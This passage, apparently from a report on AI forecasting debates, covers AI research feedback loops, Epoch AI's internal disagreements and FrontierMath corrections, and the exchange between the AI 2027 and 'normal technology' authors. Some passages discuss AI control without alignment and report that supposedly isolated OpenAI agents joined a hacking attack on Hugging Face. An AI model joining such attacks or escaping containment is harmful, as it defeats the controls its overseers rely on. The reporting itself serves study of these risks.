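Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, researchers must double their effort each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate. They set c at 6.5, measuring capabilities with Epoch AI's index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

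Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on e, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Even that figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high, implies a gain of only about 9% per point. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

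The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms are improving, and their formula gives a different threshold for each:

| Annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

Under the fastest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

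The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and most of the gain may be recent. In the employee surveys used by the AI Futures Project, the typical reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. If half of the 16 points came in those months, the gain over that period would be about 14.5% per point, just below the threshold. The surveys are a rough guide at best, but a more recent estimate could be much closer to the threshold.

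#### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Even a loop that passed the test might not last. Suppose training an AI involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the economy that could never more than double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts, with AI speeding up some parts of research until the remaining parts limit further progress. Shortages of data, experiments or human judgment could have the same effect.

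They also distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, so AI research could accelerate while most businesses hardly change. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey supports the economists' point about slow adoption, but it fits poorly with Epoch AI's prediction that broad automation would come first. That prediction could still prove right, because AI has not fully automated research either.

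Cunningham and colleagues were adding to existing economic research rather than answering a particular critic of METR. They started from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and built on later work about automation, including Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff. Bottlenecks were already a standard part of that research.

METR's report on Anthropic, published two months after the paper, attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI. This doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, because a single burst of growth would look the same at first, and Anthropic was presumably also adding staff and computing power.

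## Epoch AI's published disagreements, replies and corrections

Epoch AI lets its researchers contradict its models and each other in public. Ege Erdil, for example, was the first author of the paper on GATE, an Epoch AI model that by default predicts 23% economic growth for 2027. A week after Epoch AI announced the model, he said he didn't expect growth to pass 5% for about 35 years. Epoch AI has also had to correct its own mistakes, the most serious of which were in its maths benchmark, FrontierMath.

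### Three years or three decades

Erdil gave that figure in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast episode that Epoch AI released on 28 March 2025. He expected later dates than anyone else at the organisation, and his colleague Matthew Barnett expected some of the earliest. They compared their medians for when the economy would grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away. His median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more. Even if AI matched people at everything and ran cheaply, he was only 70% or 80% sure that the economy would grow that fast.

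Both men expected most of AI's value to come from broad automation of ordinary work. Erdil thought this was a long way off because AI was improving slowly at what he called agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change. In five years AI had gone from very bad at programming to among the world's best at programming contests. But Claude had recently needed about 72 hours to get through one cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player exactly what to do.

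He explained the difference with Moravec's paradox, which says that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in software, to go from playing chess like an average club player to playing like a world champion. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution probably never optimised them for chess. Nearly everyone can assemble furniture or cope with a change of plan, which suggests that evolution did optimise those skills and that they will be harder for AI to match.

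Barnett agreed with much of this and said that OpenAI's Operator, an AI that uses a web browser, kept getting stuck in loops. He suggested that he and Erdil might have started from different assumptions but responded to the evidence in the same way. Before Erdil knew much about AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away, while Barnett had expected it late this century.

Erdil's forecast dates had also been changing. He had debated Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy in *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023.

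| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Median time away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 4 years |
| Cotra | Nov 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 13 years |
| Erdil | Nov 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 40 years |
| Erdil | Mar 2025 | AI can do any remote job | 30 years |
| Erdil | Apr 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 20 years |

Erdil told Barnett he had been too pessimistic about maths and, more importantly, about revenue. In 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years, and he now expected that by 2028 or 2029. Barnett asked why he didn't "update all the way", since a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his dates often enough to show a bias. A month later he published a date another ten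 years earlier, without explaining the change. The difference in wording between the two milestones can't account for it, because fully automating remote work is, if anything, harder than building an AI that could do it.

### The case for twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, based his argument mainly on revenue. He estimated that all the work people could do remotely is worth roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that figure. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia had steadily added about $20 billion in annualized revenue each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He pointed to internet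 companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

He claimed that any slowdown would put full automation decades away, so the exact figure of 30% affects the date but not the conclusion. That claim is too strong. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. All seven doublings take 26 years if growth slows by 30% with each doubling, compared with 12 years if it slows by 15%.

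Erdil got a similar date by assuming that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about a two-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for all human brains. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years AI would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

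He gave full automation of remote work within ten years a 30% chance. He disagreed with AI 2027 mainly over whether AI could speed up its own development before it automated much of the economy. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within the decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for a few months while the stock of computing power at most doubled. He called his own arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, such an acceleration was about as likely as not.

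Some later evidence counts against Erdil. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. That is far short of a tenfold acceleration, but Erdil hadn't expected any substantial acceleration before AI had automated much of the economy. The AI Futures Project's own revenue method gives much earlier dates than his, partly because its dates are for the automation of coding rather than all remote work.

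### Whose forecast it is

Erdil's essay appeared in Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. On the newsletter's index page, Epoch AI says that posts reflect their authors' views and that it doesn't necessarily endorse them, unlike its formal reports and papers. The notice is undated, but the practice goes back to at least spring 2025, because Erdil wrote in the first person and mentioned that many of his colleagues had much shorter timelines. Epoch AI's essay on ten-minute tasks, which criticized how people read METR's chart, also appeared in the newsletter, so it too was one author's opinion. Epoch AI similarly presents its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, as its researchers' "candid takes".

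This makes it easy for staff to disagree, but it also means Epoch AI has no single forecast for critics to test. For example, the statement that "Epoch" expects automation in 20 years reflects Erdil's view, and Barnett would have given a different number.

### The departure to Mechanize

In April 2025 Erdil, Barnett and Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI developers automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, Barnett had already left Epoch AI by then and Besiroglu was about to leave. Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

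The departure raised a question about independence, because Epoch AI had told the public how soon AI might replace workers, and three of its researchers now had a financial interest in making that happen. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reported concern that the new company would damage Epoch AI's reputation. It also reported that one of Epoch AI's directors had posted sarcastically that this was just what he wanted for his birthday. He was clearly unhappy but didn't address the question of independence, and Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a formal answer.

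Erdil's essay came out in Epoch AI's newsletter on 26 April, days after the announcement, and doesn't mention Mechanize. Its conclusion did little to help the company, since investors would presumably have preferred an earlier date, but readers should still have been told about Mechanize. The announcement didn't put off Epoch AI's main funder, Coefficient Giving, or at least not for long. Epoch AI lists $8.5 million from it that same month, though the two may have agreed on the grant before the announcement.

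### Toby Ord and the cost of running AI

Epoch AI has also replied directly to outside sceptics. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, thinks progress may be getting too expensive to sustain. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he pointed out that METR's chart shows the length of tasks AI can do but not what the AI costs to run.

His argument concerns two ways to improve a model's reasoning. Developers can give it more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards it for solving problems. Or they can spend more on inference, the computing power a model uses each time it answers, so that it can think for longer. Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over all their users, but someone has to pay for inference for every answer.

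According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Ord compared the effects of more inference and more reinforcement learning using graphs that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. Using 100 times more inference raised o1's score on a maths contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since training raised the score roughly half as quickly, Ord calculated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more training. He found broadly similar results for later OpenAI models. He also argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer answers, which makes them more expensive to run.

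The figure of 10,000 is very sensitive to the slopes. Using 33 points instead of 30, half of 60, reduces it to about 4,300. Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the graphs had few data points. It also cited research in which one training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, though with much less computing power than OpenAI used. If o1's training curve were twice as steep, the 10,000 would fall to 100 and training would be as effective as inference.

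Epoch AI mainly replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini produced 43 million tokens (the chunks of text that models write) to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI gave the example of a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. Two years later, the job would cost $500 if costs fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold.

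Epoch AI conceded that spending more on inference is often more cost-effective than spending more on reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already do, and that the hardest new tasks will be expensive at first. It also warned that costs may appear to fall faster on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

This is a good answer to the claim that high costs will persist, but it only partly addresses Ord's worry about progress. A fall in the cost of one task over two years doesn't make the next, harder task affordable. Redwood Research tested that worry more directly by comparing AI and human costs for the same tasks, and found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost had not risen from one leading model to the next. When it limited spending on AI to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every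 three months. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that larger tasks cost more for people as well as AI, so rising AI costs are a problem only if they rise faster than the cost of human labour.

Epoch AI thanked Ord for commenting on its reply before publication. The exchange changed no published number, but Epoch AI said it had become more interested in measuring how quickly costs fall and promised a more rigorous analysis. It also acknowledged that its earlier data on falling prices were not ideal evidence against his argument.

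### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that AI models couldn't have seen in training. The best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

A contractor then complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the people who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The contractor believed most of them had thought only Epoch AI would see the questions and answers. The Decoder reported that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that Besiroglu apologised and said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier.

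In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement. But it admitted that nothing in the contract had stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that in December it had still not explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see nearly all of the solutions.

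According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to that agreement, it could have used the problems to check which versions of a model worked best, which would also tend to raise the model's score. Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI mathematician Elliot Glazer said the organization could not vouch for o3's result until it had run its own test.

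Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It now displays a notice about OpenAI's access on the benchmark's page and has reported some scores separately for the problems OpenAI can see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, among the benchmark's hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it didn't (50%). The second group may be easier, but if OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, the model would probably have done better on those. Epoch AI published its clarification in response to questions from contributors and others, so the contractor's complaint probably helped prompt the fuller disclosure.

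### Errors in 42% of the problems

The next failure was in the mathematics. On 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that a review it was conducting with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, it released a corrected version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these figures, in which Tier 4 is the hardest set:

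| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of original problems with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about 1 in 20 problems was faulty, according to Digital Applied. It thinks the argument over OpenAI's funding may have led to the closer inspection, but offers no evidence. A likelier explanation is that AI had become good enough at maths to check the answers. Epoch AI had also been trying to improve the benchmark since March 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave it $70,000 to do so.

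Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Many of the original answers must therefore have been wrong, so models lost marks for correct solutions. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. Excluding the public problems, that is a rise from about 17 of 48 to about 30 of 41. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections can't explain the whole rise even if GPT-5.5 solved all 12. The two scores come from different sources, and some of the difference is probably due to how the tests were run.

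The old scores understated how much hard maths AI could do. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all the models were tested on the same faulty problems. Epoch AI's example against Ord used scores from before the correction, but the threefold fall in cost is probably about right for the same reason.

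## The exchange between the AI 2027 authors and the normal-technology view

Correcting FrontierMath made AI look better at hard maths. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, think such scores are little help in predicting when AI will transform the economy. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. It happened to come out two weeks after AI 2027, and the two sets of authors soon became the best-known advocates of the slow and fast views.

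### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades. They separate three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Diffusion begins when a few people use the editor to make simple apps, and might end with software tailored to each person.

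Diffusion is slow because people have to change how they work. Electric power barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and train workers differently. AI may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

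Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower diffusion where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which does not help find cases that doctors have missed.

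The need for real-world feedback also slows innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, became better at chess than any person within hours because it could practise against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect better data. But that took more than two decades, since it wasn't safe to expand the testing quickly. Many organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. And some discoveries require experiments on people, which societies won't let companies expand without limit.

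"AI as Normal Technology" argues that most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are said to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at, more than the practical skills lawyers need. Forecasting questions have the same problem. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity as doing well on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science.

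Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can prevent it from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They would use audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. None of these depends on alignment, or training AI to act according to human values. They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI tools. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

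### Six objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI 2027 authors replied a few months later in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims.

The AI 2027 authors first argued that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. In any case, the AI 2027 scenario requires fast adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The argument is strongest for AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their own newest models.

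The AI Futures Project's second objection was to the idea of speed limits. It argued that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI takes longer only because it learns less from each example, and it saw no reason why that couldn't improve. One reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison, because learners made the right movements without being shown, which suggests that they had inherited much of the skill. Even if AI learned as efficiently as people do, some knowledge would still take time to produce, such as the results of a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years however clever the researchers are.

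On superintelligence, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that intelligence is too vague to measure on a single scale. The AI Futures Project replied that size is vague too. A long, thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. It also saw no reason why today's best humans should be at the limit of forecasting or persuasion, since people keep breaking records. The same reader pointed out that athletes' records improve by smaller and smaller amounts, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Neither side had much evidence about where the limit is.

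The fourth dispute was about control. The AI Futures Project agreed that audits and monitoring would help while AI was roughly as capable as people. It compared using them on much more capable AI to relying on good passwords against a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence services have excellent computer security, but they still check whether their own employees are loyal.

Both sides could cite events from 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents caused that year. In the best-known incident, METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI, a leading AI company, had therefore failed at the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But better isolation might have prevented the attack, so the incident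 doesn't show that control is impossible without alignment.

The last two objections were about which risks to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero, whereas they consider the risk of nuclear war certainly real. The AI Futures Project replied that estimates of nuclear war also depend on judgment, and noted that a quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% while another quarter put it above 40%. It added that a danger 50 or 100 years away would still deserve some preparation now, as antibiotic resistance did. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare for surprises, which narrows these disagreements, and the AI Futures Project called them about 75% allies.

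### Why Narayanan and Kapoor see no middle ground

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) declined to answer the reply point by point because they thought it mostly did not address their argument. For example, it discussed whether human brains had reached the limits of forecasting, whereas they had compared AI with people who use tools. Their prediction is testable as long as the human team has only the simple tools they originally specified. If the team can also use the latest AI, AI alone can hardly ever win.

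Proponents of the normal-technology view disputed the evidence of fast adoption. They cited a survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. This doesn't contradict the 76% figure, which came from a different study, but it shows how much measured adoption depends on what counts as use. They also wrote that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after the first release. According to fuller figures from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the 1% applies to free users, and the share of paying users was under 7%. That is still low, but paying users are probably the ones using AI for serious work.

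Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle position is hard to find because the two sides have different theories of how technology affects society, and someone who borrows from both may contradict themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that keeping to one theory makes them more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Their own guide leaves more room for compromise than this suggests. They write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. A fairly natural middle position is to expect most businesses to adopt AI slowly and still worry that an AI company could lose control of a system it had never released.

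The guide also makes the normal-technology view harder to test. Its proponents call their central claim "very weak" and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because they expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly. This is consistent, but evidence against them has to come from how people use AI, which they expect to change over decades.

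### Would automated research remove the bottlenecks?

The AI Futures Project considers AI self-improvement the key disagreement. It expected AI companies to automate their own research within two to ten years, and thought the resulting AI could then overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that these limits *should* be external, so their argument is partly a recommendation to keep them that way.

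In a hypothetical example, a new kind of AI takes 5 years to invent, 3 to turn into products and 20 to spread, for a total of 28 years. If automated research made invention ten times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall only to 23.5 years. For everything to happen within five years, the other two stages would also have to be about five times faster. Showing that AI speeds up AI research therefore isn't enough to refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

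There is now good evidence of some speedup in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the AI 2027 authors to move their dates back to 2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, which favours the AI 2027 authors. But its researchers had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

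The size of the speedup is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about construct validity applies here too.

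People also remain essential to the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Two months earlier, Naam had calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's findings may mean that the loop is stronger than he thought, but they don't show that it is strong enough to sustain itself.

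Narayanan and Kapoor's view has more support outside the AI companies. In Zvi's *AI #193*, Dean Ball of OpenAI says he occasionally meets people whose firms are among America's 100 largest and haven't adopted coding agents at all. Ryan Petersen, who runs the logistics company Flexport, reports that a large European firm told him it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, which represent employees. These are only anecdotes, but Ball at least has no obvious reason to understate how much businesses use AI. The anecdotes are also consistent with the survey described above, in which most executives had seen no effect on their firms.

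So far, AI has sped up research inside at least one company while most of the economy has changed slowly. Both sides expected something like this for the next few years, so it can't settle their dispute. They disagree about what would happen once AI could do all of the research, which nobody has yet observed. Slow adoption would also offer little reassurance if the danger came from inside an AI company, because an AI could escape from a laboratory before it had spread through hospitals and law firms.

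### The workshop and the joint essay

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop. At the workshop, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none, as their forecasts for the next few years largely overlapped, but they disagreed greatly about what would come later.

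Carlini then brought both sides together and wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in November 2025. The five other authors were Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. They defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Each side made concessions:

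| Subject | The AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | AI would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years |
| Benchmarks | High scores overstate how useful AI is in real work | AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 |
| Timing | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run |
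| Safety | Controls other than alignment help with weaker AI | Alignment is unsolved, and rapid progress in secret would be dangerous |

The agreement about normality matters most because it shows what would prove each side wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. The AI 2027 authors accept that until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably find other tasks, and businesses will adopt AI gradually.

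Part of this agreement follows from the definition, because an AI that can do everything people do, including learning new jobs, would disrupt the labour market. The two sides still disagree about whether a company could build one in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of development, while the AI 2027 authors expect automated research to be enough. They also added in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, which makes the boundary less clear.

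All six authors supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

### How the shared expectations compare with 2026

The prediction about benchmarks has held up well so far. The joint authors thought that even ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, might be saturated by 2027 or 2028. The best AI scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on a second setup that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The score on the standard setup is still short of saturation, but the predicted date now looks cautious.

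Another benchmark they named, SWE-bench Verified, shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such scores. In February 2026 OpenAI checked 138 of the benchmark's problems that AI models often failed, and at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. METR's comparison with human reviewers, described above, found the opposite error, with tests passing code that maintainers would have rejected.

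The prediction about everyday tasks is too early to judge and would be hard to judge at any time. The authors wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029, which allows for either outcome. They were holding AI to the standard of a human travel agent, who almost never books London by mistake. An AI that got 99 bookings in 100 right would still send one customer in every hundred to the wrong place. Testing the prediction therefore requires counting rare, serious mistakes, not just averaging scores. In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan published a paper on how to measure reliability.

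The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. This prediction is already in doubt in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and that the result is new. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

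If even a few of the important results are both correct and new, AI can already make mathematical discoveries. Whether it makes them independently depends on how much people helped, including by choosing the problems. Mathematics is the field where Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits matter least, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. The manuscripts are therefore weak evidence about medicine or social science.

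The results have been less impressive in AI research itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, though they fit METR's conclusion that people still make the most important contributions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay on the same evidence under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

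The joint authors also wrote that automating parts of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", until strong AGI arrived. That expectation is now in doubt. Anthropic has since told investors that it might imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, says the company seems to have crossed that threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, and finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic may not mean the same thing by "dramatic" as the joint authors did. But if progress has doubled while people still do essential parts of the work, AI research is becoming less normal sooner than the main text of the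 joint essay implied.

### The promised metrics and later changes of view

The joint authors said they were working on metrics to show which future was approaching, and told readers to "stay tuned". Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, which runs to August 2026, includes no joint metrics. The closest match is CRUX, a many-author project that began in April 2026 and tests AI on long, messy tasks, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't present it as the promised metrics. They had separately planned to turn their agent leaderboard, HAL, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. Both projects measure what AI can do, but settling the dispute about bottlenecks would also require measuring how quickly those abilities change real work.

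The AI 2027 authors have clearly revised their forecasts. In the joint essay, their medians for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, and they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not arrive before 2029. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) puts their most recent dates for AI that beats top human experts between September 2027 and September 2028. The two sides therefore no longer agree on when strong AGI will arrive. There is no sign that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments affected the AI 2027 authors' dates.

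In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades, but he has become more explicit that self-improvement could prove him wrong. In the original essay, he and Kapoor thought their argument would hold however much AI research sped up. In their September 2025 guide, they admitted that they should have said more about self-improvement, and added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this exception part of his main claim, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement caused a sharp break with the past, though he wasn't very worried about it.

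Narayanan and Kapoor made this admission while answering the AI Futures Project's complaint that they had neglected the subject, so the project probably deserves some credit for it. The more prominent wording of 2026 is harder to attribute, because by then AI companies were reporting rapid progress in automating their own research.

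## Whether debates and adversarial collaborations change minds

Narayanan and Kapoor made some concessions on self-improvement after the AI Futures Project challenged them, but one exchange can't show whether arguing with opponents usually changes people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has studied this twice. In the second study, 22 people argued about AI for eight weeks. The gap between the two sides narrowed by about a fifth, and half of the worried participants who changed their forecasts attributed the change to events outside the study.

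### The 2022 tournament

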